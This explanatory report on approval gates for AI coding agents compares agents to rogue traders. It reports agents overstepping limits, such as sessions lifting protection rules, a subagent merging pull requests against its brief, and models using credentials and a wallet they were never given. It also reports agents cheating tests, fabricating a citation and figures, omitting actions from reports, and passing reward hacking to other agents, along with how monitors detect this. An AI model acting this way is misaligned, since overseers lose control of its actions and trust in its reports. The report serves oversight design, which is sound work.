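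In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but management did not do so. The auditors had also noted a shortage of experienced back-office staff, according to The Independent. The Reserve Bank of Australia observes that the bank, which had about £350 million in capital, might have survived its losses at the end of 1994, but they nearly quadrupled over the next two months.

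### Société Générale

Unlike Barings, the French bank Société Générale separated the two roles, but it still lost €4.9 billion to Jérôme Kerviel's hidden trading, which it discovered in January 2008. The fullest account of the controls is *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors. The bank had an interest in how the story was told, and who knew about the trading is disputed. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted that his superiors were aware of his excesses, which they denied. The inspectors' evidence about forged documents is more solid, because they could check the messages against the bank's email archive.

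Kerviel took huge positions on share indices and entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel the risk. The inspectors counted 947 of these. Many had start dates far in the future, because market practice was to confirm such trades only a few days before they took effect. Kerviel cancelled them before confirmation was due and entered new ones. He also posted false accounting provisions, which staff checked only at the end of the month, and removed them before the check. Like Leeson, he benefited from knowing when the checks would come.

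When staff did ask questions, Kerviel answered them himself, using seven forged emails that appeared to come from outside firms and to support his trades. On 3 January 2008 he sent a control officer a term sheet, which sets out the terms of a deal, for eight fictitious trades. The officer noticed that it showed the trades in the opposite direction from the bank's system and raised this with Kerviel. Two weeks later an accountant asked for the documents to be verified. The control team, relying on the forged term sheets, replied that it had received the confirmations and that the entries complied.

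The fraud came to light after a routine calculation showed an implausibly large exposure to one small firm. Kerviel then named a different firm as the real counterparty and forged a document from that one too. On 18 January a manager suggested telephoning the second firm, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist. Earlier checkers had examined the evidence with some care, but Kerviel had provided it himself. The phone call worked because he could not reply on the second firm's behalf.

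The inspectors found 39 earlier alerts directly linked to the fraud, and in most cases staff had followed their procedures. Those procedures typically required them to resolve a discrepancy, which they could do by accepting Kerviel's explanation without checking whether it was true, or by letting him cancel the trade.

The separation also had gaps that an organisation chart would not show:

- The bank meant only trading assistants to enter provisions, but its software allowed traders to do so as well.
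- After his manager resigned in January 2007, Kerviel had no direct supervisor for two and a half months, and in March he validated the earnings of his own main trading centre.
- His trading assistant belonged to an independent division and was supposed to provide a first check on him, but entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question the assistant, and left the matter to the courts.

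In July 2007 the control staff asked this assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. Whether or not the assistant was complicit, the explanation appeared to come from someone independent of the trader.

### When two people decide together

Leeson and Kerviel set out to deceive their employers. Laboratory experiments examine milder dishonesty, testing whether ordinary people become more honest when they have to decide with someone else. Many organisations try to prevent corruption by requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule often called the four-eyes principle.

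In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) tested the principle using a standard corruption game, in which one participant can offer a bribe to another, who plays an official and can return the favour at other people's expense. Requiring two officials to decide together increased corruption. In the messages that the pairs exchanged, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the people who would be harmed.

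In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied pairs who decide in sequence, which is closer to how an approval works. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, rolled in private, and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player received that amount in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Honest players would match about 17% of the time.

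The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% for people who made both rolls alone, so having a partner made cheating more common. When a lie could benefit only the other player, pairs reported a match about 42% of the time, less often than people alone but still far more often than honest reporting would produce. Changing the first player's incentives had almost the same effect as changing the second's, even though only the second could complete the match. Removing the reviewer's share of the gain is therefore only one way to weaken this kind of cooperation.

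However, people may lie more in groups even without a shared payoff. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, compared the decisions people made alone with those they made in a group that could communicate. People lied more in the group, whether or not the other members gained from it. Most of the increase came from the conversation, in which people offered more arguments for lying than for honesty and came to see the honesty norm as weaker.

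*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants across 21 types of task. Groups lied more when the financial incentives were high and less when their lies harmed a third party. In repeated tasks, people lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the task went on. That increase is a reason to worry about permanently pairing a worker with a reviewer, although people in an experiment have only an hour or so to get used to each other.

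The experiments suggest that a second decision-maker helps most when that person gains nothing by approving and can see who would be hurt. The experiments probably make real approvals look worse than they are, because many of the tasks let participants lie in private with no risk of punishment, and a payment that depends on agreement gives the second person a reason to cheat that a salaried reviewer would not normally have. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many changes the team ships has an incentive closer to that of the players in the die game.

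### What carries over to agents

The case of the forged term sheets applies most directly to AI agents, because the failure did not depend on anything specific to people. A gate that accepts a test report written by the agent has the same weakness as a control officer who accepts a trader's document. The equivalent of the phone call is to get the evidence from a source the agent cannot write to.

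AI agents can also relay explanations without checking them. A reviewing agent that asks the coding agent about a discrepancy and repeats the answer in its approval adds a second name to the record but no evidence. A gate could require the reviewer to cite something it checked itself, such as a file it opened or a test it ran.

Predictable checks may be an even bigger problem with agents than with people. Kerviel took years to learn the bank's routines, but an agent with access to the repository can often read a check's rules in a configuration file. Surprise audits are a natural response, though ACFE's figures for them are only correlations.

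ACFE's dollar figures do not apply to AI agents. They reflect what people can steal and whom they can recruit, whereas an agent can start ten subagents in seconds. The main way of catching human fraudsters may not work for agents either. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's data, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Subagents working from their parent's instructions are a poor substitute for colleagues who notice something odd and have their own reasons to report it. However, a company can log every command an agent runs and keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

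The experiments are harder to apply to AI agents because their participants wanted money, cared about their partners and wanted to think of themselves as honest. It is unclear what in a model corresponds to these motives, apart from a goal that two instances share. The finding about conversation suggests showing the reviewer the code before the coding agent's arguments for it. This is a reasonable precaution, but only experiments on models can show whether it changes what a reviewing agent approves.

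The fraud cases and the experiments are about people who knew they were deceiving someone, so they offer little guidance on honest mistakes like the billing agent's division by 30.

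## An audit of code changes that agents approved

In October 2026, Manji, the technical lead at the London startup Bashi AI, could not tell who had decided to approve 71 recent changes to the company's product, although GitHub listed Manji as the approver of all of them. Nobody at the company had set out to deceive anyone. Manji's audit of the company's merge records is probably the most detailed evidence so far of what happens to an approval gate when agents work through people's accounts.

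### Agents with people's logins

Bashi AI builds software for credit funds that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for analysts to review. Prospective clients had asked how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which it would have to explain how each code change reached the product. SOC 2 does not require a second reviewer, but the company chose to use approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence of control.

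The engineering team consisted of a lead and two software engineers, who all used Claude Code. The lead ran many sessions in parallel. An orchestrator session tracked the work, wrote briefs for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Other sessions wrote code, each on its own part of the product, and could start subagents for single steps.

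Each session used the GitHub login of the lead or engineer it belonged to, not an account of its own. The lead's login could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the protection rules.

Once the company enforced its gate, a change could enter the main branch only with one approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a required check. The project-management session ran a script that approved a pull request through the lead's account if all the checks on its latest version had passed. The orchestrator ran another script that brought the branch up to date, waited for the required check and merged it. An engineer's change could therefore go from pull request to main branch without any step that required a person.

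### Recomputing the gate for every merge

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July 2026, when it created the repository, and 16 October. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent, such as a line naming it as co-author. Another 428 came from the lead's account without such a sign. Manji counted them as agent work too, because sessions opened nearly everything that account proposed. Of the 342 unmarked pull requests that could be checked against transcripts, a session had opened 330. The two groups make up 84% of the total.

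Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September. Manji searched them for commands that approve or merge code changes and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. A hand check of 30 random matches found one error.

For each merge, Manji then worked out from GitHub's records whether two conditions held beforehand:

- An account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that was about to enter the branch, and that approval still stood.
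- The latest run of the required check on that same revision had started and finished before the merge, and had passed.

A check that passes only after the merge does not count, since it cannot have been a reason to allow the merge. GitHub's protection rules enforce both conditions when they are turned on. Recomputing the conditions independently finds the merges that went through when the rules were off or did not apply.

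| Period and destination | Merges | Valid approval | Valid check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table leaves out 63 merges by a bot that updates third-party software. During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. Tests were rarely a problem, but 264 merges had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision.

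The rise from 26% to 100% on the main branch shows that GitHub's protection works when it is on. In the last two periods it cancelled 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the code, and all but one of the affected pull requests got a new approval before they merged. But the rules only check which account approved, so the score could be 100% even if no person had looked at any of the changes.

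### An unknown decider

An engineer's account gave the valid approval for 192 of the 263 merges into the main branch. For the other 71 (27%), the valid approval came only from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that a session submitted it every time. Sessions submitted the approval for all 86 non-bot pull requests that the lead's account approved after 28 September.

All 71 changes came from the engineers' accounts, which opened 78 of the 263 pull requests, so one of the lead's sessions approved nearly every change that an engineer proposed. Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work. In those cases, one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval, while GitHub showed an engineer as the author and the technical lead as the approver.

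The billing agent approved its own change through Dana's account. At Bashi AI, the change came from an engineer and the reviewing session worked for the lead, so different people directed the author and the reviewer. But the lead's sessions also ran nearly all the merges. This was self-authorisation at the merge, because the lead directed both the approval and the merge that depended on it.

The evidence does not show that all 71 merges happened without a human decision. Sometimes the lead made the decision and a session passed it on. At other times the lead left the decision to a session, with instructions to review the change adversarially. In both cases the session issued the same command and GitHub stored the same approval, and Manji did not record who had decided. Both kinds occurred, so sessions decided between 1 and 85 of the 86 approvals, and nobody can now narrow that range.

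An approval can therefore involve three different parties: the account holder, whoever issued the command and whoever made the decision. GitHub recorded the account. The transcripts, which GitHub does not hold, identified the session that issued the command. Nothing recorded the decision, although segregation of duties is supposed to ensure that a second person makes it. Manji expects an auditor to assume the lead made these approvals. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where an auditor would sample them.

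The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are no stronger evidence of human review. The study had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using agents to review code. The figure of 71 includes only merges known to rely on an agent-submitted approval, so the true number could be higher.

### Agents with power over the gate

Sessions also used the lead's login to change the protection rules. At 12:59 on 25 September, a session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with the help of its subagents, and restored the rule at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

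Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number after ten seconds. From 30 September, during urgent security repairs, scripts switched enforcement off before each merge and back on right after it. In the transition period, 18 merges lacked the required evidence; 14 of them got an approval after the merge and four never did.

Most of these suspensions were made under a recorded emergency change, so they look more like a company making exceptions to its own rule than agents evading it. They are still overrides, and agents made them easy enough to use for individual merges. Every rule change Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not show a change a person made on GitHub's website.

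With enforcement off, only the merge script still checked test results, and on 1 October it merged four pull requests that had not passed their tests. After someone re-ran a failed job, the script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check and treated the tests as passed. The company's change log listed all four as passing, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the new code may not have been at fault. The script now reads the required check.

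On 14 October the problem was the limit of what the gate covered. Agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one was based on the main branch, and each of the others was based on the branch of the one below it. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review on each. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down and merging each into the branch below it.

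Each merge changed the pull request below it, so when the orchestrator reached that pull request, its approval was for an earlier revision and the tests had not yet run on the latest one. Six of the seven merges happened this way. Their tests started eight to eleven minutes after the merge, and all passed. GitHub did not block these merges because the company protected only its main and production branches.

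No unchecked code reached the main branch. Before the combined change was merged there, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer gave a new one and the tests ran. Merging a stack privately and checking the result once is a sensible design, and the company had intended to work that way. Even so, the history shows the technical lead merging six pull requests on outdated approvals, and it is unclear whether the engineer reviewed 1,325 changed lines at once as closely as eight smaller pieces.

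Written instructions did little to hold sessions back. In August a subagent merged two pull requests and created a new one to replace another, although its research brief explicitly ruled out acting on its findings. The subagent's report did not mention this, and the lead found out from a routine query. The team turned such incidents into standing corrections for later sessions to read. Of 45 that it wrote between 21 September and 8 October, three were backed by a technical mechanism, seven were partly backed by one, and 35 existed only as text. A text-only correction works only if a session receives the file and follows it. A model helped to sort the corrections and nobody repeated the sorting, so the split is approximate.

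### When a review changed the outcome

Manji asked both engineers how they reviewed. One rated the statement that they had read and understood every changed line at 3 out of 5, and the other at 4. The first said that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, while the engineer checks the agents' findings, edits the text and decides whether to block the change. The engineer still decides, but mostly about problems that an agent has already noticed, and is likely to miss anything the agents missed.

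Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times, and it failed three times even though it had passed on the company's server. The author fixed it before the merge. The other engineer gave trying boundary values as an example. They found it less useful to read only the changed lines, or to approve a change again after an update that had not altered it. The telephone call that exposed Kerviel's trades worked because it also checked them against something outside.

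The first engineer also approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the pull requests without the fix. A reviewer who wants a fix before the merge has to request changes and withhold approval until the fix is made.

Neither engineer was confident that they knew whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a given pull request, rating their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5. Other reviewers seem to want this information. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests, and they put more weight on the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent than on the usual cues about authorship. A reviewer who doesn't know that an agent was involved has no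 reason to ask who prompted it.

### Counting only people's approvals

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own identities, so that the record at least shows when an agent acted. That alone would not stop agents from approving changes. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent could approve a colleague's change under its own name instead of the lead's, and the approval might still count.

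The rule that counts approvals therefore has to exclude agents. A repository can contain a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which files, and the repository's protection rules can require an approval from someone on that list. If the list names only people, agents can still comment on a change but can't supply the required approval. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer option that requires approvals from named teams for certain files, such as two reviews from the security team for any change to login code. This would also exclude agents if the team were made up only of people.

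Both options fail if an agent can still use a listed person's login. The lead would be on any such list at Bashi AI, so a session using the lead's login would pass as before. People's approval credentials have to be kept where agents cannot reach them, and the list has to be protected from agents' edits. Manji would also let only people change the protection settings, which would have prevented sessions from suspending the rule. In an emergency, a person would then have to switch the rule off, which is slower but leaves someone who can explain the decision.

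Most of the eight items on Manji's checklist are proposals. Only the repaired merge script was in place during the study. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account, although the company planned to separate their identities before the audit.

### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub applies some of this separation to its coding agent, Copilot. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Without this rule, someone could ask Copilot to open a pull request and then approve it themselves, and the record would show two parties when only one person was involved. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of 121 documents covering four coding agents, GitHub's controls and the vendors' terms, found that Copilot's agent also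 cannot approve or merge its own pull request. A separate Copilot feature can merge one on a user's instruction once GitHub's other rules allow it.

The requester rule would have caught the billing agent if it had been Copilot, because Dana had asked for the fix. It would probably not have affected the 71 merges at Bashi AI, even if GitHub had extended it to Claude Code. The engineers had requested those changes, so the rule would have excluded their approvals and accepted the lead's.

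Copilot can also review code changes. By default its approvals do not count towards those a repository requires, but an organisation can make them count, or leave the choice to each repository, unless its enterprise has ruled this out. Repository administrators can limit the approvals to certain files, according to GitHub. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. GitHub chose a less safe default for its automation service, Actions, before coding agents were common. In 2022 it added a setting to stop Actions from supplying required approvals, but left those approvals counting by default so as not to break existing workflows (GitHub, 2022).

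Copilot's reviews are not fully independent, because it takes its review instructions from files in the repository and, as GitHub explains, reads the version on the branch under review. This is meant to let people try out new instructions before merging them. But an agent could add a line to its own pull request stating that the billing calculations need no further checking, and Copilot would treat that line as guidance. An administrator who lets Copilot's approvals count should at least keep the instruction files off the list of files it may approve.

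Cursor, a rival coding product, handles a similar problem more cautiously. Farrag and Saber report that its agent can approve pull requests below a risk level that the user sets. If a pull request changes the approval policy, Cursor uses the policy from the branch that the change would merge into or, failing that, requires a person to review the change.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. By default, it blocks the agent from approving its own pull requests and from merging any that no human has approved. Farrag and Saber note that this safeguard is off in headless runs, where no person is at the keyboard. An unnoticed approval seems most likely in those runs. It is also unclear whether the second model could tell when an agent has given an approval under a person's name.

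Teams have to switch on most such protections themselves. Farrag and Saber examined 15 mechanisms that can hold up an agent's work until someone or something has checked it, and found that users could disable, bypass or neglect to enable 13 of them. GitHub's audit log for organisations is also incomplete, because it records that an account submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change or only commented on it. Manji took that information from the pull requests, which do record it.

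### Beyond one company

The paper covers one firm, Bashi AI, which has three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights and chose which incidents to write up. Manji also manages both survey respondents, who may have held back criticism. Claude helped to analyse the data and draft the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and the company will not release the transcripts, so outsiders cannot match the commands to approvals themselves. The main findings embarrass their author, so they are less likely to be exaggerated, but the paper could still leave things out.

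Manji found no published study of this problem inside another company that relies on such records. The nearest comparisons come from public repositories. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both, so about 16% of the total had a recorded review by a person.

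Part of this reflects the repositories rather than the agents. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, AI-written ones were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human-written ones (71% against 65%). There was a larger difference in who reviewed them, as 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests had only human reviewers, against 25% of the human-written ones. Across the whole sample, over a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code.

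Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents, mostly from mid-2025. Automation carried out only 54 merges. A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of them. For the other 21, it is unclear from the logs whether a person had set up the automatic merge in advance or an agent had acted alone.

But Chung and Hassan classified each actor by account type and by whether its name contained a word such as "bot" or "copilot", so an agent working through a developer's ordinary login would count as a human. This may also partly explain their finding that people start nearly all the work with some tools and agents start nearly all of it with others, since some tools commit code under the user's name. At Bashi AI, their method would have counted nearly every merge that a session made through the lead's account as a human decision.

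## Tests and evidence written by the agent that relies on them

All 263 changes that entered Bashi AI's main branch under the enforced gate had passed the required check. The strength of that evidence depends on the tests in the check, and a coding agent often writes tests itself, just after writing the code. The agent can then supply the test result it needs, as it can supply its own approval.

### A rounding rule and five tests

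Suppose a phone company's tariff charges students half price for calls and rounds half-cents up. A 25-cent call should then cost a student 13 cents. An agent writes the pricing function using Python's built-in rounding, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number. The function rounds 12.5 to 12, so the company loses a cent. It prices a 75-cent call correctly, because 37.5 rounds to 38 under either rule, but it undercharges for every second odd-numbered price.

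Whether a test catches this depends on where its expected answer comes from:

| Source of the expected answer | What the test requires | Faulty code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tariff, read correctly | A 25-cent call costs 13 cents | Fails | Passes |
| The agent's belief that halves go to the even number | A 25-cent call costs 12 cents | Passes | Fails |
| The output of the agent's own function | A 25-cent call costs 12 cents | Passes | Fails |
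| The tariff, but loosened after the test failed | A 25-cent call costs 12 to 14 cents | Passes | Passes |
| The tariff, for a price that doesn't reveal the fault | A 75-cent call costs 38 cents | Passes | Passes |

An agent could produce the 12-cent test by misreading the tariff or by copying its function's output, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the test. The 12-cent test also does lasting harm, because it will fail when somebody corrects the code. The loosened test is easier to defend, since programmers often allow a small tolerance for rounding. The 75-cent test is correct, but it passes whether or not the fault is there.

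### Tests that confirm the bug

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that faults in model-written code frequently reappear in the tests that models write for it. Tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently of the code.

A second agent that did not write the code may still write tests that confirm its bugs, because reading the buggy code may be enough to mislead it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared the tests that models wrote from buggy code with those they wrote from the fixed version. Given buggy code, a model wrote on average about 138 tests that confirmed the bug (3.84% of its tests) and 104 that exposed it (2.98%) by failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one. The other 93% did neither. Reasoning models, which work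 through a problem before answering, tended to confirm more bugs than other models when given buggy code, so a stronger model is not an obvious remedy.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes one such case, in which a model read a faulty implementation, mistook the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour, and wrote a test that required it. The paper also examines coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs, which many companies use to measure test quality. Coverage correlated at least moderately with finding bugs when models wrote the tests from bug-free code. But the code that reaches a gate may contain bugs, and a gate that required high coverage would accept the 12-cent test, because that test can run every line of the pricing function.

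Tests catch more bugs when their expected answers come from a written specification. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined code that five models generated, repeating the generation ten times. Deriving expected results from a plain-language description of the task improved fault detection, but the tests remained unreliable until a person checked them. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also attributes the tests' effectiveness to the specification, and adds that writing a correct one still takes a human.

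The most important separation, then, is between the test's writer and the code. Writing the tests first does this, because there is no code yet to copy from. Using a second agent does it only if that agent works from the tariff and does not see the pricing function. Neither arrangement helps if the code and the test share a misreading, as the billing agent's did.

### Whether agents' own tests help them succeed

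*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that write tests produce better code, as many developers assume. The study covers 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark's own tests determine whether an agent has solved an issue, so the agent's tests do not affect its score directly.

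The runs covered six leading models from late 2025. For four of them, Chen and colleagues compared the standard prompt with one that either asked for a new test file or told the agent not to write one.

| Model | Issues solved, standard prompt | Issues where it wrote a test file | New instruction | Change in issues solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | None | | |
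| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | Write tests | −5 | −3.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | Write tests | 0 | +9.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | Don't write tests | −13 | −49.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | None | | |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | Don't write tests | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote tests by default and still ranked near the top. When told to write them, it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

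This does not show that tests are useless. Kimi K2 Thinking's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so tests may have helped it somewhat. Agents in every condition could also run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code without saving a file. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, in some cases with slightly different versions of the surrounding software.

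In all five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, the test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. On the issues it solved with the help of test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 printing statements and 5 checks. Printing is a sensible way to find out what a program does, but a printed value can't make a test fail. If a gate requires only that the test file run without an error, a file that prints 12 cents for the student's call will pass.

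### Getting a test to pass without doing the work

The agents discussed so far were trying to write fair tests, but agents also cheat on tests that other people wrote, by editing them or by writing code that passes them without doing the job.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents cheat to pass tests. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by requiring a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so every pass counted as cheating.

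GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when Zhong and colleagues altered one expected answer, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained programming problems with one altered answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. These rates are closer to what happens when a test is wrong, which is common enough in real projects. They do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

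The experiments also tested several defences:

- Wording had a large effect on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. On the SWE-bench tasks the effect was much smaller, from 66% to 54%.
- Hiding the tests from the agent cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
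- Making the tests read-only restored the honest performance and stopped edits. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing, but agents could still write code tailored to the tests.
- Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

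The last result suggests that some cheating happens because agents have no honest alternative to passing a gate. Zhong and colleagues allowed up to ten submissions and gave feedback on the failed tests, but an agent that concluded the task was impossible had no way to report it. A company can easily add a way to do this, but somebody has to read the reports.

Reviewing the finished work catches some of the remaining cheating. Models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can involve several files. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding tests the agent had not seen improved detection only slightly. They used the unseen tests to detect cheating on tests the agent could still reach, so this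 result does not contradict the benefit that Zhong and colleagues found in ImpossibleBench from putting all tests out of the agent's reach.

Agents may also learn reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check, from each other. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejection was a poor deterrent, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat. A gate that rejects a doctored test should therefore also keep it out of any shared record that other agents read.

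### Current cheating rates

The models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 20 newer models. The tracker measures how often an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

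| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences between models mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 spans 1.2% to 7.8%.

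Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating not only if it tampers with tests, but also if it crosses a boundary it should respect or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The rate for tampering with a gate could therefore be well below the figures in the table. The fall from GPT-5's 76% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure progress, because Gray Swan's tasks, unlike those GPT-5 was given, are not built to be impossible.

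The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a model to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

The table can still help a company choose a model. If Gray Swan's rates carried over to its own work, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would see about 8 cheats with GPT-6.2 Astra and over 600 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even 8 a day is too many if any of them can release a payment, so the company would still need the gate with a low-rate model, though the gate would have fewer cheats to stop.

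### A source made to order

Agents can also create the evidence they cite. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had worked out an answer by running Python code, but its instructions asked for a browser citation and it had no web page to cite. The model uploaded a file and cited that instead, as Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI said this had happened multiple times, the earliest in October 2025, but did not say how often.

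The answer may well have been correct, but a reader who saw the citation would have thought someone else had published the same thing. The honest course was to show the calculation, which would have been better evidence than most web pages, but the instructions asked for a source and the model did not have one. The impossible tests put agents in much the same position. If the instructions had accepted either a source or a reproducible calculation, the model would have had no reason to invent a source.

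A gate that checks only whether the link works would accept the uploaded file. To catch it, the gate would need to check who created the file and when, and reject any file that the agent wrote or that appeared after the task began. Neither check would be enough if the agent could upload through another account, so the gate should also log uploads made from the agent's machine.

In another of the September cases, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county. It used exposed credentials without authorisation, still did not find the figures, and made them up. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June case in which a model completed a test task by paying from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned." In both cases, the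 model treated having a credential as having permission to use it, as the billing agent did with Dana's login.

Separating the producer of evidence from its consumer keeps an agent from writing its own evidence, but it does little good if the separate producer makes the evidence up. In a case from 6 October, an automated grader, which OpenAI uses to judge other models' work, tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. The gate still needs some way to check the grader's reports, such as rerunning a sample of the tests they describe.

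Training may encourage this behaviour. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model and makes the same cheat more likely next time. On this view, an automated grader is also a check, and a model that cheats it during training may keep cheating in its later work.

OpenAI warned that its reports are individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). A single case can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour and that a particular gate would let it through, which is often enough to justify fixing the gate. It cannot establish how common the behaviour is or whether newer models do it less. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May and June, but that clustering could reflect where the company looked as much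 as when its agents misbehaved.

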